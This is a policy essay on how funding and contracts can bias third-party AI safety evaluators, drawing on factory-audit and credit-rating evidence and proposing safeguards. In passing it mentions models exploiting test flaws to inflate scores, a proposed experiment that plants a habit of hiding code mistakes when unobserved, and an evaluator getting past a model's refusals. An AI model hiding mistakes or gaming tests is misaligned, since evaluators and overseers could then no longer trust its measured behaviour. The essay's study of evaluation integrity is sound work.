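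In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to measure how accurate the audit reports were and test whether different incentives would improve them. They studied all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit, and randomly assigned about half to new rules for two years.

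The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

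The engineers also remeasured pollution at some of the factories still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that is legal but not suspiciously clean. The engineers found 19% of readings in that range.

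Across all pollutants, the old system produced false reports of compliance for about 29% of readings. The new rules reduced that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. The standard error was 3.9 points, so the reduction is plausibly between about 16 and 31 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect on pollution itself was less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. The standard error was 0.10, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also contributed a lot to this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11, though they argue that those readings were genuine and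 should count in full.

The share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit.

### What caused the improvement

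Critics of developer funding cannot rely on the Gujarat experiment to show that changing who pays makes auditors honest, because every factory under the new rules got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few factories to test each part separately.

They also doubt that the parts would have worked alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors would still have had a reason to be lenient. If auditors were randomly assigned but the fee was too low to cover the measurements, they would have guessed instead of measuring. And an auditor who got a higher fee with no risk of a recheck could have kept the extra money without doing better work.

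When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09). This suggests that the bonus itself helped, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. The bonus can't explain the whole effect of the new rules, because auditors working under them were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

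Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at the factories they audited under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones or from giving auditors more money overall. Certified professionals reported differently on similar factories depending on the terms of the job, which makes it hard to rely on the integrity of an AI evaluator's staff as a sufficient safeguard.

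Like Gujarat's factories under the old rules, AI developers can decline to rehire an evaluator. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same standard procedure can expect similar numbers, and the law sets a limit. AI evaluators, by contrast, have no agreed measure of how deceptive a model is, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. An evaluator can therefore soften a report without stating anything false, and this would be hard to prove by rechecking the work.

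The penalties also differ. About 10% of the Gujarat factories that submitted audits had lost their electricity or water at least once in the year before the experiment, whereas a developer whose model does badly in a voluntary test can usually release it anyway. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because factories feared how the regulator would respond. Without a similar threat, better incentives for AI evaluators might produce more honest reports without changing the models much.

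The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up many of their readings, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything similar. The experiment is evidence of which way repeat business biases auditors, but it comes from a place where the effect was very strong.

### Bond ratings and the value of a good name

Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to do good work when there are few auditors. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they say that having few firms is not enough by itself, pointing to recent American history in markets such as credit rating, where a handful of agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts.

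Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

While only Moody's was charging issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

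The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by around 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised ratings only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. If it had adopted a more generous method, it would presumably have raised the others as well.

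Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conflict of interest caused the increase. Their comparison shows that ratings rose, but not that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P could have been too harsh before 1974. Settling that requires knowing which borrowers later defaulted. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) provides some of this evidence by comparing firms according to how long they had been with their rating agency. Firms with longer relationships had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those firms' bonds.

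Of these studies, Mählmann's is the most relevant to the worry about an evaluator's next contract. The study is observational, so an unmeasured difference between old and new clients could explain the result. However, the benefit was larger for firms with more incentive to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to pressure it, which fits a conflict of interest better than an innocent explanation.

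The main defence of charging issuers for credit ratings comes from the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). The think tank argues that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

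That shows the ratings contained information, but not that they were unbiased. If an agency raised every rating by one category, the safest securities would still have the highest ratings, but an investor who relied on the label "AAA" would take more risk than she thought. Similarly, an evaluator might rank five AI models correctly by how dangerous they are but understate the danger of all five. The evaluation would still help a customer choose between them, but it would mislead a government deciding whether to allow any of them.

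Charging investors doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, a draft paper by Fazeli (2020), found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits some investors, who want risky, high-yielding bonds to have good ratings because regulations then let them hold less capital against those bonds. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe could likewise bias an evaluator towards alarm.

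The need for repeat business is probably a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for rating agencies. A rating agency has many issuers as clients and can lose one without much harm, whereas an AI evaluator that depends on fees has few developers to sell to. Reputation is also a weaker protection in AI. Investors eventually learn which bonds defaulted and can compare that record with the ratings, but if a model that an evaluator passed never causes a disaster, the evaluator may have been right, the developer's other safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model.

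### Studies of money in AI research

Research on funding in AI itself mostly counts financial ties. The best-known early example, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared the technology industry's support for universities with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to win over scientists. They examined computer scientists at four prominent universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies.

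That finding is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT and most of the organisations that now specialise in evaluating AI models, and it concerns professors, who have salaries and often tenure. An evaluation company with three clients lacks that security. Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with tobacco was also about strategy, and they did not measure whether the professors' results favoured their funders.

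Newer work, including Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study of social media research and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, also counts ties, which helps to show where bias could arise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties behind 49% of articles, but that figure would be the same whether company money had distorted all of those papers or none of them.

To measure bias, researchers have to compare findings with each other or with the truth, as the studies of drugs, factories and bonds did. The FrontierMath dispute came close to providing such a comparison, but the two scores for o3 weren't directly comparable, and one came from the developer while the other came from an organisation it had paid. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research is also a single case, and it is between an unpaid evaluator and the company itself, so it doesn't show how a paid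 evaluator would have judged the same models.

No published study appears to compare the findings of paid and unpaid AI evaluators. Claims about whether developers' fees have biased AI safety evaluations therefore rely on evidence from other industries and on individual cases.

Simply comparing published reports wouldn't show whether funding changes findings. Apollo charges for its work and METR doesn't, but they tend to study different questions, which could account for any difference between their findings. Evaluators also get different amounts of time and access. And Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

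### What a proper test would need

A better study would give paid and unpaid evaluators the same model, the same access and the same deadline. The organisers would also need to know which flaws the model has, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. They could instead train known flaws into copies of a model, such as a habit of hiding mistakes in its code when nobody appears to be checking. They could then count how many of these flaws each evaluator reported and record how serious the evaluator said they were.

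To test whether funding changes findings, researchers would have to choose at random which evaluators the developer paid. Otherwise, any difference in findings might be due to the firms that accept fees being better or worse at the work. The payment should also come with a realistic chance of further contracts, because evidence from bond ratings and factory audits suggests that the hope of repeat business matters at least as much as the fee itself.

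Such a study would have to be large by the field's standards. If unpaid evaluators reported 80% of the flaws and paid ones 50%, the organisers would need about 39 flawed copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If paid evaluators reported 65%, they would need about 138 in each group. Both numbers far exceed the handful of assessments that METR listed for the first nine months of 2026. Shorter tests of smaller models would make samples of this size manageable, but they would provide less evidence about the long investigations that matter most.

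The hardest part would be keeping the experiment secret. An evaluator who knows she is in an experiment on bias will probably take care to be harsh, whoever is paying her. Gujarat's auditors revealed their bias because they expected no one to recheck the chimney emissions of their ordinary clients. An AI evaluator would likewise have to encounter the flawed models in what looked like ordinary paid work.

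## Rules that limit a funder's influence

Nobody has run such an experiment, so people who write rules for AI evaluators borrow from older professions, mainly financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues collect many of these rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, contains several. Most of the rules block only one kind of influence.

### Fees, consulting and large clients

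The simplest rule is that a fee must not depend on the result. This prevents funders from paying bonuses for favorable reports, but researchers may still hope that a favorable report will lead to another contract or invitation.

Brundage and colleagues also want strict boundaries between auditing and other work, such as consulting. Under such a rule, Arthur Andersen could not have earned consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. The rule is harder to apply in AI because evaluators often help fix what they find. Suppose an evaluator gets past the refusals of M, the hypothetical model that knows some virology, and then advises the developer on a new filter. If the same evaluator came back to test the filter, it would be judging its own advice. A strict rule would require a different firm to run the second test, if another firm had the skills.

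A firm that only does audits can still depend heavily on one client. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should avoid "material" dependence, meaning so much income from one client that a reasonable person would doubt their independence. They report that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

If an evaluator can get no more than 15% of its fees from any one client, it needs at least seven clients, because six paying equally would each supply 16.7%. A 10% ceiling would require at least ten. Even seven may not be enough under the 15% ceiling if they pay different amounts. If one developer buys an audit for $1 million and six others buy assessments for $300,000 each, the first supplies 36% of the total.

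Few companies build the most capable models, and METR's spring study covered only four. If an evaluator sold each of those four a $300,000 assessment, it would need $2 million in total fees to keep each company's share at 15%. The remaining $800,000 would have to come from other companies, each paying no more than $300,000. With a 10% ceiling, the evaluator would need $1.8 million from elsewhere.

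Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold. They add that a firm could stay below the threshold by serving less advanced AI companies or doing work other than audits. The non-audit work would have to be for other clients, because consulting for the same developers would raise their share and make auditing harder to separate from consulting.

Having more clients also creates a security risk. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. A rule that pushes evaluators to serve seven competitors may therefore make each company less willing to give them access.

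A ceiling on the share of income from any one developer makes it easier for an evaluator to survive losing a client, though the evaluator will still want to keep that client. If a harsh report lowers the chance of another contract by 30 percentage points, an evaluator that gets half its income from that developer loses 15% of next year's expected income, while one with seven equal clients loses 4.3%. Very large firms such as Accenture can stay under the ceiling too easily, so it would make sense to apply it to the evaluating team as well as to the whole firm.

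None of these limits covers free credits or access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. Across twelve African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing or the models had at most partial independence. This is partly because the paper defines independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests. A simple contract term could still reduce the problem by making credits irrevocable until the evaluator has published.

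### Shares, recusal and job moves

Brundage and colleagues say that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess. In a footnote, they suggest a looser rule that would bar only the lead auditor from holding shares in the developer and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They worry that so many AI experts own shares that excluding them all would leave too few auditors.

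The lead auditor would then have no shares to protect when writing the conclusions. But M's virology specialist could own $1 million of the developer's stock and still score M's exam, as long as she disclosed the holding. Her scores would largely determine what the lead auditor could conclude. It would be safer to let shareholders explain how the developer's systems work but bar them from scoring and drafting.

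A shareholder in the developer might also do most of the audit work while the lead auditor is only a figurehead. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing. They leave open how to treat indirect holdings, such as units in a fund that owns part of the developer.

Recusal, which takes a person with a conflict of interest off one assignment, is more flexible than a ban. A firm can keep an expert who owns shares in one developer and have her assess the others. But if a small firm's only two virologists both used to work for the developer being assessed, recusal leaves nobody to grade the model's answers on virology. Recusal also can't help with a conflict that everyone at the firm shares, such as the hope of another contract.

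Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. The wait prevents a new auditor from assessing systems she built at the developer a few months earlier. It also makes a job offer from the developer less effective as a reward for an evaluator. Suppose the developer's job pays $200,000 a year more than the evaluator's. Over the next five years, an evaluator who moves at once gains $1 million, and one who has to wait a year gains $800,000, so most of the incentive remains.

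Requiring evaluators to report job talks immediately and leave the assessment would more directly address cases like that of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Long cooling-off periods also do more harm in a small field, where they can exclude too many people. When that happens, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of developers work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. They want auditors to justify and prominently disclose any such exception.

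### Registering the method in advance

Conflicts of interest do less damage if the evaluator has few choices left after seeing the results. Advance registration limits those choices by having the evaluator record the questions, measures and standard for success before testing starts. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which is accepted in the sciences, for audits.

Suppose a model is dangerous, but each of five reasonable measures of its virology skill has a 20% chance of making it look safe. An evaluator who commits to one measure has a 20% chance of getting a falsely reassuring result. If she tries all five and reports the most reassuring, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the measures err independently. She can do this without falsifying any figure, and perhaps without noticing that she is favouring her client.

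Registration cannot improve a weak plan, and the developer may have helped write the plan. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope as they learn, and they want room for loosely structured red-teaming, both of which are in tension with registration. An evaluator can have all three by separating the planned tests from later additions in the report.

Publishing the plan before the test could also help the developer prepare the model for it, so the evaluator could give the plan to a third party and publish it afterwards. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the test questions and answers without the evaluator's consent. They suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive material that could later show whether a model had trained on the test. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's similar promise about FrontierMath, and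 a canary would allow at least a partial check.

### Publishing without a veto

These precautions are wasted if the developer can block the report, as the approval clause in OpenAI's published contract excerpts would apparently allow. Developers have secrets that an evaluator shouldn't publish, but a contract can protect them with three provisions, without giving the developer a veto.

One rule gives the developer a fixed period to review a report, for example 15 business days. If the developer hasn't replied by then, the evaluator may publish. This leaves time to correct errors but prevents the developer from delaying the report until after the launch by not answering.

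The second rule lists the only grounds on which the developer may remove something. The list could start from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* According to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI, the post argues for maximum transparency but would let evaluators withhold test data on weapons or hacking and insights into jailbreaks. Publishing these could help criminals, and future models might train on the test data. A developer could reasonably add customers' data and details of a model's architecture, which Anthropic can already remove from METR's reports. "Commercially sensitive information" would be too broad a ground because it would cover bad safety results.

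The third provision requires the evaluator to state publicly what the developer removed, on which ground, and whether the conclusions depend on it. Suppose M's evaluator finds that M outscored most of the virologists who took the same exam, and her draft includes the exam questions and a prompt that got past M's refusals. The developer could remove the questions and the prompt, but not the score, since knowing the score wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen. The published report would give the score and explain that the developer had withheld the exam questions as hazardous.

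The developer and evaluator will sometimes disagree about whether a passage fits one of the grounds. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes between auditors and developers. The evaluator should be free to publish the undisputed parts in the meantime, because otherwise a developer could delay the whole report by disputing one sentence. Brundage and colleagues also propose recording the developer's comments and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record, so readers can see what the developer objected to and how the auditor responded.

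Evaluators who work inside a developer need to keep their notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists company-managed devices, activity logs and terms for revoking access as possible security measures, but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine the assessment. If an evaluator's only notes are on the company's laptop and the company revokes her login, she may have no notes to publish from, even if she has the right to publish. The paper recommends settling access, security, independence and legal protection before the review begins, while the evaluator can still decline the job.

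A clause of this kind protects the conclusions better than the evidence behind them, as the redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic showed.

### AEF-1

The first version of AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, dates from December 2025, the month eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 has 26 authors, including people from METR, Transluce, AVERI and Epoch AI, so evaluators largely wrote the rules for their own work. That gives them a reason to ask for generous access and time, and perhaps to set lenient rules on their own funding.

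AEF-1, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the minimum is letting evaluators ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they could also inspect its internals. Charnock and colleagues add that AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators any relevant information about the model's training, its standing instructions, its known weaknesses and the developer's own test results. Evaluators should also be able to retrain the model if its users can.

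AEF-1 also calls for enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time for thorough work, and transparency about methods. Evaluators should control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 for the rule that pay must not depend on results, and say it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Requiring evaluators to disclose dependence is weaker than limiting it, and the standard apparently allows an evaluator to have one dominant client.

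AEF-1 is difficult to enforce. Several evaluators have adopted it, but that does not oblige a developer to give them anything. An evaluator that gets too little time, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra, can turn down the work or report that the conditions were inadequate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that AEF-1 is written for evaluators that already have access, so it can't help one that no developer invites.

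### OpenAI's guidance and the European access levels

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, is mostly about measurement. It asks evaluators to report which claim they tested, how they set up the model, how much effort they allowed, and how they checked that the score was valid. The table compares the playbook with AEF-1 and three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for the European Union's code of practice.

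| Subject | AEF-1 | OpenAI's guidance | Levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough to assess the property under test | The model's reasoning, where evaluators need it | Three levels, up to full access to the model's internal numbers |
| Time | Often 20 business days or more | No minimum, but reports state the time and budget | At least 20 business days, and more at the top level |
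| Choice of methods | The evaluator's | Recommended setups, with a baseline in OpenAI's own tool | No rule |
| Payment and conflicts | Pay independent of results, disclosure of conflicts | No rule | No rule |

OpenAI's guidance does address testing too little, which can produce a reassuring result without anyone lying. In hacking tests by the British institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A developer that paid only for the smaller budget would get a more reassuring report. OpenAI wants reports to state the budget and, if performance was still rising, to describe the score as a lower bound.

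It also recommends that reports show how evaluators treated doubtful successes. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded cases in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. An evaluator who wanted to please a client could report only the figure the client preferred, so readers need to see both.

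OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its programming tool. This is a reasonable minimum, because many users work with the model this way, but limiting evaluators to the developer's recommended setup would conflict with AEF-1. OpenAI's guidance sets no rules about payment, conflicts of interest or the right to publish, so an evaluator could follow all of it while depending on OpenAI for its entire income.

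The European code has a different gap. It tells developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't say what each requires. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each:

- Level 1 lets evaluators question the model, read its written reasoning and use versions without safeguards. They get basic information about its training and more detail about its safeguards.
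- Level 2 also lets them retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to each word, along with more detail about the developer's own tests.
- Level 3 gives full access to the model's internal numbers and the developer's complete test reports.

Even the first level requires more than some evaluators have had. Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. METR's later assessment of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, but it examined the company's broader research, not just one model.

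Fixed access levels would reduce access dependence, because a developer that owed every evaluator Level 2 access couldn't reserve it for friendly ones. But Charnock and colleagues let the developer choose the level based on its priorities and the model's risks, and their levels don't determine who gets invited. They acknowledge that people may interpret the code differently. Basic terms vary too, since they count access to a model's written reasoning as black-box and others call it gray-box.

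RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, makes shared language and access tiers the first part of its proposed framework for outside access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, draft rules would entitle the European Commission, for its own evaluations, to every level of access that a developer gives its employees, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Private evaluators working under the code have no comparable right.

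### Whether disclosure is enough

Many of these proposals call for disclosure where a ban would be impractical. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, and an evaluator may even feel freer to be lenient once she has warned readers about it.

Evidence from other fields partly supports the objection. Sponsored drug trials report more favourable results even though most declare their funding, and Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though the regulator knew who paid them. Brundage and colleagues claim only that publishing the terms of an audit and following industry standards "may improve audit quality" when clients pay. No published study appears to have tested this with AI evaluators.

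Disclosure might still help readers discount a report, but they need to know by how much. In the example of 100 models, the risk of a serious flaw after a clean report was 4.8% with the good tester and 11.1% with the compromised one. A reader who learns of a conflict and thinks the tester is equally likely to be good or compromised will estimate the risk at about 8%, which is too high for the good tester and too low for the compromised one.

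RUSI's paper on access discloses that Google supported the project. Readers therefore know to look carefully at any advice that would suit Google, such as strict security controls on evaluators. But they can't tell from the disclosure whether RUSI would have written anything different with another funder.

The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders need it to enforce the other rules. They can't check compliance with a 15% ceiling unless the evaluator publishes each client's share of its income, or with a cooling-off period unless they know when people changed jobs. A general statement such as "we receive funding from AI companies" doesn't help, because it is equally true of an evaluator that gets 1% of its income from one developer and one that gets 90%.

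## Letting someone else choose or pay the evaluator

An evaluator that discloses every client still has an incentive to please those clients so that they hire it again. Removing that incentive requires someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. A pooled fund, a compulsory levy, an insurer, a government institute or a licensing system could each take over some of the choosing or paying, but each would also give evaluators an incentive to please someone else.

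### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that developers would pay into and an independent nonprofit would run, with advice from industry and civil society. When a developer had a model to test, the fund would choose and pay the assessor. The idea comes from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

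The proposed contribution, 0.05% of a developer's capital spending on general-purpose AI, would grow with the industry. But a developer that builds its own data centres has much higher capital spending than one that rents computing power, so two developers with equally dangerous models could owe very different amounts.

The fund would fix the worst problem with contracts. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost a firm $900,000 in expected income because it made the developer less likely to hire the firm again. If the fund assigns work regardless of whether the developer liked the last report, the firm avoids that loss. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period and giving them a protected channel for reporting interference.

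But the fund itself could then lose income over a harsh report. Suppose four developers each pay it $10 million a year, and a harsh report makes one of them 10 percentage points more likely to leave. That reduces the fund's expected income for the next year by $1 million, and a nervous manager might start picking gentler assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions against companies that retaliate. Apart from bad publicity, the harshest sanction a voluntary fund could impose is expulsion, and an expelled developer would save $10 million a year.

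A voluntary fund also couldn't make a developer hand over a model. Koivula and Tlaie don't say who would see the finished reports, either. If only the fund and the developer saw them, the public would know that the assessor was properly chosen, but not what the assessor found.

Keeping the fund independent could be difficult too. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. They cite the Meridian Institute's running of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, but the Forum has since taken over that fund. If it also took over an assessment fund, developers would choose assessors collectively rather than individually, and they share an interest in easy tests.

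The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health, shows that a pooled fund can work. For most of its history, the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have each supplied about half of its core budget, but neither chooses the studies. One committee of scientists selects them. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit the funders.

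In the late 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute commissioned a new team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team reported that the original results largely held up. Carmakers had therefore helped pay for work that strengthened the case for stricter pollution rules.

An AI fund that relied on developers alone would be easier to cut off financially than the institute, which gets half of its money from an agency that also regulates the carmakers. The carmakers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. AI assessors also can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, while scientists can measure a city's air without a carmaker's permission.

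### A compulsory levy

A legislature could stop developers from leaving the fund by requiring them to pay into it. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its run rate, the annual revenue implied by its recent sales, was over $47 billion. A 0.1% levy on that amount would raise about $47 million a year.

The British AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, or roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic alone would raise about $47 million, more than half of that budget. The same money could instead pay for 47 audits at $1 million each, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' range for a deeper audit. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so the supply of auditors might limit the number of audits more than funding would.

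The run rate is unaudited, though, and companies usually calculate it by scaling up a recent month or quarter, which gives a figure higher than the past year's revenue when sales are growing quickly. If a company with a $47 billion run rate had sold $12 billion in its last full year, a levy on that year's sales would raise $12 million. A legislature should use audited revenue, which Anthropic will have to publish if it sells shares to the public.

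A levy on revenue would give the public body a small stake in the industry's success. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's sales by 10%, the body would lose $4.7 million. The legislature could avoid this by fixing the total budget, at $100 million for example, and dividing the cost among developers in proportion to their revenue. If one developer's sales fell, the others would pay more to cover the difference.

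Splitting the bill by revenue is also a problem because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company that gives away a powerful model might owe almost nothing, even though anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards. A minimum charge for training a large model would partly solve this.

Under a levy, a public body would normally select the evaluators, and the law could require it to publish their reports. The United States funds oversight of auditors in a similar way. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and required publicly traded companies to fund it through a fee. Companies can still lobby for a lower rate or friendlier appointments, but a single company can't punish the evaluator by cancelling its payment.

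### Insurers

The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, proposes that governments require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose money, so it would want an accurate assessment. The insurer would choose the evaluator, though the developer would still pay for the assessment through its premium and would presumably choose the insurer.

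In an example with invented numbers, the law requires $1 billion of insurance, and a model has a 2% chance each year of causing harm that uses up all of it. The insurer's expected payout is $20 million a year. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 1% and the insurer charges $12 million, it loses $8 million a year on average. An insurer that understands this will stop hiring the evaluator, whereas a developer would be pleased with it and might hire it again.

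However, an insurer would be slow to learn of its mistake. At a 2% annual risk, the chance of ten years without a claim is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A manager who undercharged to win customers would probably look successful for a decade. Meanwhile, the developer could buy cover from the most optimistic insurer, which may not have the money to pay a claim.

Insurance also works worst for the largest disasters. An accident that did $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer in the example no more than one that did $1 billion, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay for research into what would make an accident that much worse. Koivula and Tlaie, who want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies with credible assessments, acknowledge that AI risks are more systemic and global than those in the car industry. They also want clearer liability laws, without which an insurer could ignore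 any harm that a court wouldn't blame on the developer.

The public might learn little from an insurer's assessment. An insurer that spent $1 million on one has no obvious reason to publish it, since competitors could use the findings to set their own premiums. A high premium would suggest a problem, but the public couldn't tell from it whether the problem was hacking, biology or poor management. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore need to make insurers publish their evaluators' main findings.

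Voluntary products already combine auditing with insurance standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one offered jointly by an American accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company. It pairs a standard examination of a company's security controls with the insurer's certification for AI agents, including new tests every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in this market's growth. A company that chooses to buy such a certificate is also under less pressure than one that can't legally operate without insurance.

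### Government institutes

When a government institute tests a model, taxpayers pay, so the institute doesn't need a developer's fee or a donor's approval. The institute chooses the staff and the questions, and officials decide how much of the report to publish. The institute can also compare what a model can do with intelligence about real attackers, which a private firm may not be allowed to see.

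Public funding doesn't give an institute a right of access to developers' models, which is why Britain's institute had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models in 2025. An institute has that right only if a law requires developers to provide their models. When access is voluntary, its officials have to stay on good terms with developers, for much the same reasons as METR does.

Government funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Ministers who fund an institute may want AI companies to invest in their country, or may have promised that a model is safe to use in public services. If the institute found a serious flaw, it could embarrass the minister as well as the developer.

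Political support for government review can change quickly. In 2026 US President Trump ordered a voluntary government review of powerful AI models before release, 17 months after he abolished an earlier review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft gave the government 90 days, but the signed order gave it 30. A consultant told the outlet that Trump had delayed the longer version after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

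Thirty days is about 21 working days, so the shorter review still just meets the minimum AEF-1 suggests for many independent evaluations. The larger weakness is that developers can decline to take part. A president who has abolished one review and created another could abolish the second, and an institute facing that risk will find it hard to recruit people for long projects.

### Licensed private verifiers

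Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball want private organisations to do much of the regulating. In Hadfield's regulatory markets, the government would decide what safety results it wants and license private regulators, and developers would buy oversight from those regulators. Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers.

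They argue that legislators and agencies understand leading AI models less well than the companies that build them, and that a detailed rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Private verifiers work more closely with the technology and can change a test within weeks. Verifiers also compete with one another, which should reward those that find better and cheaper ways to check a model.

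Competition among verifiers rewards better checking only if the customer wants it. AI Frontiers objects that the customer would be the developer under the leading American proposals. A developer that wants to launch next month may prefer the verifier most likely to approve its model.

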